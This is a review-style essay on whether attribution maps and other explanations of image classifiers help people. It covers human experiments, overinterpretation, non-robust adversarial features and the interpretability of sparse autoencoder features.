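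A network can classify a photograph correctly from scattered pixels that are nearly useless to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) took tiny photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, and repeatedly removed the pixels that mattered least to a network's confidence until only 5% were left, about 50 per photograph. Three networks still classified 92% to 95% of these reduced images correctly, about as many as with the full photographs. Four people classified 19% of a sample correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

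The remaining pixels were partly specific to the network that had selected them. A second network of the same design, trained separately, classified only 26% of the images correctly from the pixels the first had selected. The first network could therefore have relied on these pixels even though people could not interpret them.

### Comparing people and networks on equal terms

An experiment can show that people or networks choose better content only if it holds the visible area, connectedness and edges constant. The earlier reveal tests did this only in part. In 2019, people and networks chose from the same 50 segments, which made the edges fairly similar. But the segments differed in size, and people's order may have revealed neighbouring pieces of the object while a network's order revealed pieces scattered across the photograph. In 2024, every fragment covered 5% of the photograph, but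 the drawn regions were smooth, the gaze regions were scattered blobs, and XRAI's regions had sharp edges.

A fairer test would convert human and network maps to the same segments and reveal equal areas in the same number of connected pieces. Researchers would also need to check whether people can recognise the object from the region's outline alone. Clicktionary's rules made it hard for teachers to draw an object's outline with patches, but a MorphoSHAP region can have the same outline as the object. Researchers could fill the visible region with plain grey and ask new participants to name it. If they still recognised a lighthouse, its silhouette would have been enough, and the pixels inside would have contributed little.

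Giving human-selected and model-selected regions the same shape can make a map less faithful to the model. Merging the pixels that Carter and colleagues isolated into a connected patch would make them easier for people to recognise, but the patch would include many pixels that the network did not need and leave out some that it did.

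## Highlighting features when the whole image is visible

Reveal tests show viewers only a region of the image, so they measure what that region contains. In ordinary use, people see the whole photograph with an attribution map laid over it, so the map doesn't reveal any more of the object. It can still draw their attention to a detail they would have missed, such as a spot on a moth's wing. It can also help them decide whether to trust the network's label, for example when the label is "wolf" and the map highlights only snow.

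### Judging whether a network's label is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether attribution maps help people check a network's answers. Their 320 lay participants saw photographs, each with the top label from ResNet-34, a convolutional network, and the network's confidence in that label. They then decided whether the label was right. Half judged ImageNet photographs, and half judged photographs of 120 dog breeds.

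Each participant used one of five kinds of help. One group saw only the confidence score. A second group also saw a Grad-CAM map, and a third also saw a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the class the highest score. Another group saw a heatmap of the most conspicuous object, made by a separate program that used no information from the classifier. The last group saw nearest neighbours, the three training images of the predicted class most similar to the photograph according to ResNet-34's internal features. The researchers dropped SHAP after a pilot study because its maps were too noisy to be useful.

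A third of the photographs had a right label and a third a wrong one. The researchers had altered the remaining third with adversarial attacks, so that the network gave a wrong label. The researchers sorted the photographs by how misleading the confidence score was. Easy ones had a right label with high confidence or a wrong label with low confidence, and hard ones were the reverse. The table gives the percentage of right decisions, first for all photographs and then for the unaltered ones by difficulty:

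| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet: all | Easy / medium / hard | Dogs: all | Easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4 | 85 / 74 / 60 | 61.7 | 77 / 52 / 45 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 88 / 75 / 59 | 60.6 | 77 / 58 / 40 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 92 / 71 / 58 | 56.7 | 73 / 52 / 43 |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1 | 89 / 72 / 56 | 61.7 | 77 / 56 / 44 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1 | 93 / 71 / 65 | 57.2 | 78 / 50 / 40 |

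On ImageNet, the attribution maps made almost no difference. People did best with nearest neighbours, significantly better than with either Grad-CAM or the conspicuous-object map. Before each question, everyone had seen a definition and three sample images of the predicted class, so the advantage came from seeing similar examples, not just any examples. For dogs, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or nearest neighbours than with the confidence score alone.

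All these figures are low. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have been right 67% of the time. The ImageNet groups did only slightly better and the dog groups did worse, although participants did not know how many of the labels were wrong.

#### A gain on typical photographs

The researchers also estimated the results for unaltered ImageNet photographs in their usual proportions, where most labels are right. Automatically accepting every label above a certain confidence would have been right 80.8% of the time. People shown only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and people shown the best heatmap were right 88.8% of the time.

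This is the strongest result for heatmaps in the study, but it depends on very few decisions. About three quarters of the photographs in this estimate are easy, and most of those are labeled correctly. According to the appendix of *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, people who saw only the confidence score wrongly rejected about 8% of these correct labels, while people who saw Grad-CAM rejected about 2%. Each group made only about 100 such decisions, so a difference of six answers probably accounts for most of the gain. The conspicuous-object map also beat automatic acceptance by about six points, which suggests that part of the benefit was unrelated to what the classifier used.

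For dogs in their usual proportions, automatic acceptance was right 81.1% of the time. People were right less often with the confidence score alone or with any heatmap, and slightly more often, 82.9% of the time, with nearest neighbours.

#### Accepting wrong labels

Some explanations made people more likely to accept the network's labels. Half of the labels on unaltered dog photographs were right, but people with only the confidence score accepted 67% of them, and people with Extremal Perturbation or nearest neighbours accepted 73%. People caught 32% of the wrong labels with Extremal Perturbation and 42% without it. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the attribution maps often covered the dog's whole face, which looks convincing whichever breed the network predicts. The conspicuous-object map often covered the whole body or something irrelevant. People who saw it rejected more labels and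 therefore caught more of the wrong ones (46%), apparently because the map looked poor.

#### Automated scores and experts

Three common automated scores compare a heatmap with a box drawn by people around the object. They measure whether the map's highest point lies inside the box, how much the two areas overlap, and whether the overlap exceeds half. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the scores correlated with people's accuracy on the same photographs at 0.15 to 0.22. All other correlations were between -0.12 and 0.07. However, only about two people judged each photograph with each map, so their accuracy on it was usually 0%, 50% or 100%. Data this coarse would hide all but a strong relationship.

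The researchers repeated the ImageNet task with 11 experts in machine learning. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time and the six who used nearest neighbours 76.7%, similar to the results for lay participants. Knowing how Grad-CAM works did not seem to make it more useful. However, no experts worked without an explanation, so it is unclear whether Grad-CAM helped them at all.

### When the map comes from the wrong network

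If people use a map to judge a network, a bad map should make them more cautious. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* by asking 1,058 people to guess a person's age from a photograph. The answer is a number rather than the name of an object, but the same question applies. In most conditions, participants also saw a network's guess.

The age guesses all came from the same good network, but the maps shown with them differed in quality. Some maps came from that network and highlighted the eyes, wrinkles and mouth. Others came from a network trained on photographs in which the brightness of the background indicated the person's age, and these maps often highlighted the background. A third set were random blobs near the edge of the picture.

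| Condition | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 10.0 |
| Network alone | 8.5 |
| Person with the network's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and its own map | 8.0 |
| Guess and the background network's map | 8.5 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 |
| Guess from a network introduced as "Pat" | 8.0 |

The network's guess helped people, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. Presenting the network as a fallible teammate with a name and a picture worked as well as showing the proper map. The averages fall in the order expected from the quality of the maps. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of one year, so it could have missed a benefit of a few months.

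Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the network's. Faulty maps did not significantly reduce trust, even when the network's guess was inaccurate. Some participants noticed that the highlights were in the wrong place but accepted the guess because the age sounded right. They could see the face, so they could check the guess more directly than by using the map.

### Preference, trust and accuracy

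After the age experiment, participants rated how reasonable and understandable the explanations were. The proper maps scored 5.4 out of 7, the background network's maps 5.1 and the random blobs 4.7. Favourable ratings therefore do not show that a map contains useful information, or any information about the network.

The largest recent comparison of explanation methods nevertheless relies on ratings. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) introduced PASTA, a dataset of human judgements covering 20 methods and 1,000 images. Twenty-four trained annotators rated explanations on questions such as whether an explanation matched how they would explain the class, whether they could trust it, and whether it was easy to understand. They also answered two questions about how much the explanation changed when the researchers altered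 the image.

The annotators generally preferred heatmaps to explanations that list named concepts, and tended to favour methods such as LIME and SHAP. Nguyen and colleagues, however, found SHAP too noisy in their pilot study. The difference may come from the version of SHAP each team used, since scoring segments produces much cleaner maps than scoring pixels. Annotators also rated maps for ResNet-50 higher than maps for two transformers. Kazmierczak and colleagues suspect that many attribution methods suit ResNet-50 because researchers developed them on it.

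PASTA also includes a program that predicts the ratings, and the researchers used it to pick the explanation that people would probably like best for each image. This could make explanations more pleasant to read, but the question that asks whether an explanation matches the rater's own measures plausibility. If a network had relied on snow to recognize a wolf, people would rate an accurate map of the snow lower than a misleading map of the wolf. The researchers therefore propose using the predicted ratings together with tests of faithfulness. None of the six questions measures whether explanations help people make better decisions.

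In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026), revised heatmaps improved participants' accuracy, confidence and trust. The study concerned networks that match images with text, whose heatmaps can highlight a dog even when the text is "cat". The researchers reduced this problem by removing from the text's internal representation whatever it shared with related words. They then showed 200 people photographs of at least two objects with either the old or the new heatmaps. Participants chose which of two objects the network was focusing on, or "none of them", and rated their confidence. After learning the answer, they rated how well the heatmap had worked.

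The new maps improved all three measures significantly. But the task was to read the map, which people could do by naming only what it highlighted. The result shows that the new maps conveyed the network's target more clearly, but not that people would classify the photographs better or notice more of the network's mistakes.

### Predicting a network's answers

Maps have worked better when the aim is to understand the network. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), 1,150 people learned to predict how a network would classify new images. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers, with or without attribution maps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. A control group saw maps of what catches the eye, which contained no information about the network.

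The researchers used three networks, each with a different pair of classes. The first distinguished huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, a task most people have no expertise in. The third was an ordinary ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the two animal pairs, half of the networks' answers were wrong, so people could not succeed just by recognising the animal.

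| Correct predictions in the last test (%) | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Uninformative map | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |

Across all three tests, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a method that covers parts of the image significantly helped people predict the biased network's answers. For leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped, but less. None of the six methods helped with foxes. More faithful maps were not more useful, and some of the methods that the deletion test rated most faithful were among the least useful for huskies and leaves.

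#### Where and what

Colin and colleagues argue that an attribution map shows where the network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. The location is enough for huskies and wolves, because people who see that the highlights fall on the background can notice the snow. If a map highlights a fox's ear, however, the network could have responded to its length, its colour or the shape of its tip. Someone who doesn't know which feature mattered cannot predict the network's answer for the next fox.

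To test this, the researchers compared the highlighted regions of the two classes using a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. The more alike the regions looked, the less useful the maps were, and for foxes the regions were very similar under every method. This fits the argument, but the data come from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. The biased network's answers followed a simple rule, whereas the fox network's mistakes may not have followed any rule that people could learn from 15 examples. In that case, a description of what the network had detected might not have helped either.

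The argument also fits the results for dog breeds. Highlighting a dog's face does not show a layperson which facial feature distinguishes an Eskimo dog from a malamute. Nearest neighbours show whole examples of the class, but they helped little when the wrong breed looked almost the same as the right one.

### What people need to know already

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) offers a theoretical reason why maps can help people predict a network's labels without helping them classify images. It distinguishes three things a person might want to know about an image: its right label, the label the network will give it, and whether the network is wrong. When there are only two classes, anyone who sees the network's label and knows whether it is wrong also knows the right label, so finding errors is as hard as classifying the image.

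An attribution map is computed only from the image and the network. The theory assumes that the network's answer already makes the best use of what the network has learned, so the map adds no evidence about the right label beyond that answer. People can still learn from the map how the network behaves, but it can improve their judgement of the label only if they combine it with something they know about the task.

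The map for the photograph labelled "wolf" highlights snow, which shows that the network responded to it. To conclude that the label is doubtful, a viewer has to know that snow is not part of a wolf and that other animals live in snow. Without that knowledge, the viewer would have no reason to consider snow worse evidence than fur.

People's beliefs about a task can also be wrong or too general. In experiments that accompany the theory, participants agreed with the network more often when the researchers removed participants' prior knowledge of the task, and also when an explanation matched their intuitions. A dog's face is where most people expect to look, so a map that highlights the face can make any breed seem right. Chen and colleagues point out that these experiments support their approach but do not directly test the theorems.

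The theory allows for some kinds of help to be useful. It applies to explanations derived from the network, whereas nearest neighbours are labelled training images, so they can also teach people about the classes. A map can also remind people to use knowledge they already have. For example, someone who knows that two birds differ in their beaks may still forget to look at the beak.

### Human and network highlights on birds

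*Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me* (Chang, Pang and colleagues, 2021) is the closest thing to a direct comparison of human and network highlights on whole photographs. Participants saw a photograph of a bird and had to find the same species among five others. Fifty participants then retried the 2,407 trials they had got wrong, with a few regions of the first photograph highlighted.

The first set of highlights was based on what laypeople notice. Crowd workers had described each bird in words, and a network matched their phrases to parts of the photograph. The second set marked the parts that a network trained on species labels weighted most heavily. The third marked parts that this second network used but the laypeople's descriptions left out. Participants corrected 40% of their errors with the first set, 47% with the second and 53% with the third.

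This suggests that highlights help most when they point out something people would not have noticed. It also agrees with the theory, because participants could compare the beak or wing with the other photographs once they knew where to look. Highlighting three regions gave the best results, and people complained of clutter when seven were highlighted.

The percentages overstate how much the highlights helped, because people given a second try at a five-option question will sometimes succeed even without highlights. Chang and colleagues did not report a second try without highlights for comparison. They also included trials that participants had previously got right but left them out of the results, so it is unclear how often highlights turned a right answer into a wrong one. The differences between the three sets are more informative, but a network located the laypeople's regions by matching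 words to places in the photographs, and its errors may have made those regions less useful.

### Teaching by changing the image

Networks have helped people most in teaching, where people learn from corrected examples and then work without help. In the experiment by Mac Aodha and colleagues, described earlier, the program highlighted parts of photographs for learners and also chose which photographs to show, favouring typical ones with compact heatmaps. Some of its advantage over earlier teaching programs may therefore have come from this selection.

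Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, used a network to change the photographs themselves. They started with a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. Changes that raise such a network's score for a class tend to make sense to people, which is not true of ordinary networks. For each training photograph x with the right class y, the program looked for the change δ to its pixels that maximised

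$$L_y(x+\delta)-\frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{c\neq y}L_c(x+\delta)\qquad\text{with }\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$$

L is the network's score for a class, and C is the set of classes. The program raised the score of the right class and lowered the average score of the others, while the limit ε kept the total change small. It found the change by following the gradient. Unlike a gradient map, this method changes the image and shows people the result.

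The altered photographs showed some features more clearly. The spots on the wings of one moth species became larger, and a melanoma's irregular border and mixed colours seemed to stand out more. In a related test with familiar animals, the program also weakened misleading context by blurring or almost erasing buffalo standing behind an antelope.

Novices learned to distinguish four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or harmless from precancerous colon tissue. They classified 128 training images and learned the right answer after each one. The program began with the easiest tenth of the images, as judged by the network's score, and altered them most strongly. It then added harder images and halved the strength of the alterations after every 16 trials. The last 32 training images were unaltered. The test used 40 new, unaltered images without feedback.

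The full method raised test accuracy for all three tasks. Measured from the level of guessing, the gains were 58% for moths, 72% for skin lesions and 33% for colon tissue, and training took 20% to 23% less time. For moths and skin lesions, where guessing would give 25%, the researchers also tested parts of the method:

| Training images | Moths: test accuracy (%) | Skin lesions: test accuracy (%) |
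|---|---|---|
| Random, unaltered | 47 | 38 |
| Random, altered less and less | 58 | 45 |
| The same altered images in mixed order | 53 | 39 |
| Unaltered, from easy to hard | 49 | 44 |
| The same easier images in mixed order | 58 | 45 |
| Full method | 60 | 47 |

Altering the images helped even when they weren't chosen for being easy, so people learned something they could apply to ordinary images. But choosing easier images, leaving them unaltered and showing them in mixed order worked equally well. The full method was faster than either approach alone, but not significantly more accurate. A network can therefore help people learn an image class just by identifying clear examples of it.

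Like Colin and colleagues, Talbot and colleagues distinguish showing learners where to look, as heatmaps do, from showing them what to look for, as their own method does. A learner who sees a heatmap over a moth's wing still has to work out that the spot matters, while an enlarged spot is hard to overlook. The experiment had no group that learned from heatmaps, so it cannot show which method works better. The methods also differ in purpose, since a heatmap is meant to explain the network's answer for the photograph as it is, while an altered photograph shows what would have made the network more certain.

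Changing the images can also teach people the wrong thing. Strong alterations tended to turn all harmless moles into smooth, uniform blobs, which makes the difference from melanoma clear but hides how varied real moles are. Most of the skin images came from people with pale skin. Talbot and colleagues warn that the program might make melanomas look more like those typical of pale skin, and that learners might then be worse at recognising them on darker skin.

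## When a network's features can be called interpretable

Teaching experiments and tests with highlights measure whether features help people. Many papers call their features interpretable without running such tests. Zytek and colleagues searched 19 leading conferences and journals for machine learning papers published since 2015 that contain the phrase "interpretable features" or an equivalent, and found 106. Of these, 47 used the phrase without elaborating, and only 30 gave a definition or a way to measure it. Only 18 of the 49 papers that claimed their methods produced interpretable features offered a concrete definition.

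Of the 30 papers that gave a definition or metric of interpretability, seven treated features as interpretable if people had selected or designed them, or if they were similar to such features. Only one of the 106 papers measured interpretability directly in a user study. In that study, 35 people received the definition and formula of a feature and calculated its value for new data. This task tests whether people can follow the formula, but not whether the feature makes sense to them.

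Zytek and colleagues argue that human choice and readable wording are not enough to make features interpretable. In one of their examples, social workers used a tool to help decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse. The tool's model, a linear regression, is one of the simplest kinds, and it gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20. It used more than 400 features that people had created by hand and described in plain English. The researchers showed the social workers how much each feature contributed to the score, and found that most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation.

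Some features were hard to parse, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others were clear but puzzling. One expert could not imagine why missing dates of birth for two parents should lower the risk. Better wording would solve only the first problem. The expert understood the feature about missing dates of birth well enough to doubt the model, which is one purpose of explanations. The evidence comes from the researchers' own projects, but one clear case is enough to show that hand-made features can confuse the people who have to use them.

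The review cites the 2019 crowdsourcing study for its result on how helpful human-selected features are, and also for the idea that models may generalise better if they use only features that make sense to people. As explained earlier, the study's three networks provide very little evidence for that idea.

Zytek and colleagues also propose a list of properties that make features useful to different people, such as whether a user could recompute a feature from the raw data. They limit the list to data in tables and say that images need a separate discussion. One important difference is that patches of a photograph lack the names that table columns usually have, so people may recognise a patch at once and still be unable to say what it is.

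### Four properties under one word

When researchers call an image feature interpretable, they may mean any of four things:

- **Used by the network.** The network's output depends on the feature. Deletion and insertion tests try to measure this.
- **Recognisable to people.** People can tell what an image shows from the feature alone, or can find the feature in a new image. Reveal tests measure the first of these abilities.
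- **Nameable.** People can describe the feature in words, and different people give similar descriptions. Reveal tests do not measure this. The workers who recognised the coil from two segments in 2019 had to name the object, not say what about the segments gave it away.
- **Useful for a task.** Knowing about the feature helps someone do something, such as notice a wrong label or predict the network's next answer. The experiments with whole photographs measured this.

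A feature can have some of these properties without the others. The snow behind the wolves had all four, at least for people trying to predict the biased network's answers. The missing dates of birth were easy to name and affected the risk score, but they confused the expert who had to use the score. The edges that Guided Backpropagation highlights help people recognise a picture, even though the method highlights much the same edges when applied to an untrained network.

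### Pixels that are enough for a network

Carter and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that a network can classify images using features people don't recognise. They say a network "overinterprets" an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in parts that mean nothing to people. As described earlier, their networks classified small CIFAR-10 photographs from 5% of the pixels about as accurately as from full photographs, while people mostly failed to classify them from so few pixels.

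To find these pixels, the researchers used a search called backward selection. The software masks each pixel in turn with the average value over all images and runs the network each time. It then permanently removes the pixel whose loss lowers the network's confidence least, and repeats this until no pixels are left. It then restores the pixels in reverse order of removal until the network's confidence in its original answer is high enough. The restored pixels are called a sufficient input subset.

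Suppose a picture has four pixels and the search removes C first, then A, D and B. The network's confidence is 0.70 with only B restored and 0.99 with B and D restored. If the required confidence is 0.99, B and D are the sufficient subset. SHAP would divide the credit among all four pixels, whereas this search identifies only a few that are enough to reach the required confidence.

At a required confidence of 0.99, the average subset covered 2.2% to 2.5% of a CIFAR-10 photograph, or about 25 of its 1,024 pixels. The full search would take about four billion runs of the network for one ImageNet photograph, so the researchers used gradients to choose 100 pixels to remove at a time. Inception-V3 needed 9% of the pixels on average to reach a confidence of 0.90.

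#### The test with people

The human test used 100 CIFAR-10 photographs that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. The four volunteers saw 5% of each photograph's pixels, then 30%, then 50%. Carter and colleagues report that the volunteers' accuracy rose from 19% to 40% and then 68%. People classify about 94% of full photographs correctly.

This test measures recognisability, and it probably underestimates what people could do, because the volunteers had no practice with such pictures. Practice helped networks. Those trained on full photographs performed at chance when given a random 5% of the pixels, but new networks trained on random pixels classified 50% to 54% of photographs correctly. The volunteers also saw no randomly chosen pixels, so the test does not show that the pixels selected by the search are harder to recognise than others. The comparisons of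 highlighted regions suggested that scattered pixels are difficult for people however they are chosen.

#### Real patterns or products of the search

Carter and colleagues tested whether the selected pixels contained real information about the classes or exploited quirks of one network. They trained new networks on only the selected 5% of each training photograph and evaluated them on test photographs reduced in the same way. Accuracy was between 92% and 95%, almost the same as with full photographs. The researchers concluded that the pixels contain valid statistical patterns that people do not notice.

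The conclusion is plausible, but the pixels may be less informative than the result suggests. The search selected pixels in each test photograph to preserve the original network's answer, so the new networks may have partly learned to infer that answer from which pixels were selected. Similarly, when Rong and colleagues retrained a network on gaze data, the position of the visible area may have provided clues to the bird species.

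The results for ImageNet are less striking. Inception-V3 reached 71% accuracy when retrained on the selected 10% of pixels and 65% when retrained on a random 10%. Almost any tenth of the pixels therefore contains most of the information needed to classify these photographs. The researchers did not test people on the ImageNet photographs, for which 10% is nearly 9,000 pixels.

The network also doesn't necessarily rely on a sufficient subset when it classifies the whole photograph. One image can contain several such subsets, and the two versions of the search found different ones. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-based version favoured pixels near the edges much more than the original version did. The search also tries a vast number of masks and keeps those that preserve the network's confidence, which makes it somewhat like an adversarial attack. This may help explain why a second network usually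 couldn't classify images from the pixels selected for the first.

Some evidence still suggests that overinterpretation matters in practice. The sufficient subsets were smaller for photographs that the networks misclassified than for those they classified correctly. When the researchers randomly removed a fifth of the pixels during training and testing, the sufficient subsets were larger. The networks' accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted photographs rose by five to six percentage points, while their accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by one to three.

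Some of what the search found was meaningful. In an ImageNet photograph of a giant panda, the subset included bamboo, and in one of a pizza it traced the plate and the table. Carter and colleagues count these as overinterpretation because the pixels lie outside the object. But bamboo, unlike 51 scattered pixels, is context that people could recognise, name and perhaps use.

The researchers argue that if a network relies on meaningless pixels, a faithful explanation method should highlight them, even though the result looks useless.

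### Predictive patterns that people do not notice

Backward selection leaves a few pixels unchanged and hides the rest, while adversarial attacks can change the whole picture by amounts too small to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that such attacks succeed because networks rely on patterns that genuinely predict the class but that people do not perceive.

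For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any number that one can calculate from an image, such as how furry it looks, and not a part of the image. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = -1, they call a feature f useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the most damaging small change δ to the image:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\delta}\;y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Bigr]\ge\gamma$$

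The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over all images x, and ρ and γ are positive thresholds. Suppose a feature's average agreement with the label is 0.1, but an invisible change to the images can lower that agreement by 0.3. The feature helps classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature non-robust.

To test whether non-robust features are enough to learn from, the researchers built training sets that look mislabelled. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, and altered it slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", although people would still see a dog. They trained new networks on thousands of such pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels:

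| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Restricted ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, with new labels set by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the most convincing. The fixed rule might relabel every dog as a cat and every cat as a ship. A network that learned from what people see would then call a real dog a cat and be wrong almost every time. The new networks were right far more often than the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10, so they must have learned from the invisible changes.

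This experiment shows that networks can use non-robust features, and that they learn them even when visible features are available. It does not test whether people could recognise the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues infer that people could not, because the changes are so small and the pictures still look like the original object.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concludes that as long as networks rely on predictive features that people can't understand, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Methods that make explanations look sensible would only hide part of what the network uses. The paper proposes changing how networks learn instead. Fel and colleagues tried this with the neural harmonizer, though it is unclear how far their networks stopped using evidence that people don't use.

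#### Objections to the experiment

Two replies in 2019 limited the claim without overturning it. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Gabriel Goh showed that some visible information could leak into the training set with random labels and account for a small part of the accuracy of networks trained on it. Ilyas and colleagues answered that assigning labels by a fixed rule controls for this, since any visible information would then point to the wrong class. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit predictive patterns in the data, and networks could not learn to classify ordinary photographs from them. Non-robust features are therefore not the only source of adversarial examples.

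Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether non-robust features are useful in general. They created pictures containing only robust or only non-robust features, trained networks on them in four ways, and compared the results with training on natural images. For a set of small ImageNet pictures, ordinary training on labels with non-robust features reached 65% of the accuracy achieved with natural images. When the network learned to remove noise from pictures without using labels, the figure was only 14%, compared with 86% for robust features.

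Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training. However, they extracted the features from a network trained on labels, which may partly explain why the features suited that kind of training best. Their result makes non-robust features look less like general knowledge about dogs and cats, but a network trained on labels can still use these shortcuts, so an explanation of that network has to account for them.

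#### Whether people could learn to understand these patterns

Other replies question whether the patterns are beyond human understanding. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people had to pick the label a computer would give to each adversarial image. They did well above chance for most of the images. This suggests that at least some adversarial images contain something recognisable, although the people may have noticed only a faint resemblance, and choosing from a few labels is easier than naming the pattern.

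According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with visible features of the object. These may be easier to interpret than adversarial changes suggest. Other non-robust features respond to accidental patterns in the dataset that are unrelated to visible features.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a different explanation. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. If 100 features share 20 dimensions, they cannot all point in independent directions, so activating one also slightly activates others. An attacker can change many unrelated features slightly so that the side effects add up to a large error in one of them. The change looks like noise to people because the features are related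 only by their overlap inside the network.

On this view, an incomprehensible change can be a mixture of features that would each make sense alone. This could also explain the experiment with mislabelled pictures, because a network trained on such mixtures would still learn something about the useful features in them. Gorton and Lewis tested part of their theory in tiny artificial networks. More superposition generally made these networks easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, using an indirect measure of superposition.

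Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of artificial network to connect this theory with that of Ilyas and colleagues. The data had 30 strong features to represent robust features and 70 weak ones to represent non-robust features. Networks trained to resist attacks dropped exactly the 70 weak features. This result depends heavily on the design, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, which an attack could easily overwhelm. Elimadi leaves open whether reducing superposition makes real networks easier to interpret.

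Under both explanations, networks respond to patterns that look like noise. If these patterns are accidents of the dataset, people may never find a sensible description of them, but if they are mixtures of ordinary features, a tool that separates the features could make them understandable.

### Testing features inside networks

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express another network's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally, each entry represents one concept. Researchers often treat these entries as interpretable, but *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin et al.) tested whether people could understand them.

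The study compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained to assign class labels. The other four were foundation models, which serve as a starting point for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text.

For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, the researchers selected the three features in each network that contributed most to the output of a simple classifier added on top of the network. This was meant to ensure that they tested features the network used, or at least features the added classifier used.

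Participants learned about a feature from nine photographs that strongly activated it, heatmaps showing where it was active in each, and an artificial image generated to activate it as much as possible. They then did one of two tasks. In the first, they clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph, which tests whether the feature is recognisable. In the second, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, which tests whether it is nameable.

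The researchers scored each click by how active the feature was at that point, with 50 as the level of chance. For the descriptions, a program measured how well the words matched the parts of the photographs where the feature was most active. Unrelated words and images scored 0.19 on this measure. Another program measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people:

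| Network | Locating the feature | Fit of description | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People could locate the features of every network better than chance. But all four foundation models scored lower on the first three measures than ViT-B, which is about the same size. Both tasks used ImageNet photographs and features that mattered for ImageNet classes, which may have favoured networks trained to assign labels.

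The size of the gap also depends on the attribution method. The researchers had used RISE to decide where each feature was active. When they scored the same clicks with another method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP.

Participants were most confident that they understood DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what the features were. Confidence is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether people understand a feature.

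#### Why the participants had no answers to choose from

Earlier studies of this kind usually showed people two new images and asked which one activated the feature. Colin and colleagues checked whether people could succeed without understanding the feature. They replaced the most informative example images with ones that revealed almost nothing about the feature, but kept the examples that did not activate it. People still chose correctly 60% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 54% of the time for a vision transformer, when guessing would give 50%. They could rule out an image because it resembled the examples that did not activate the feature.

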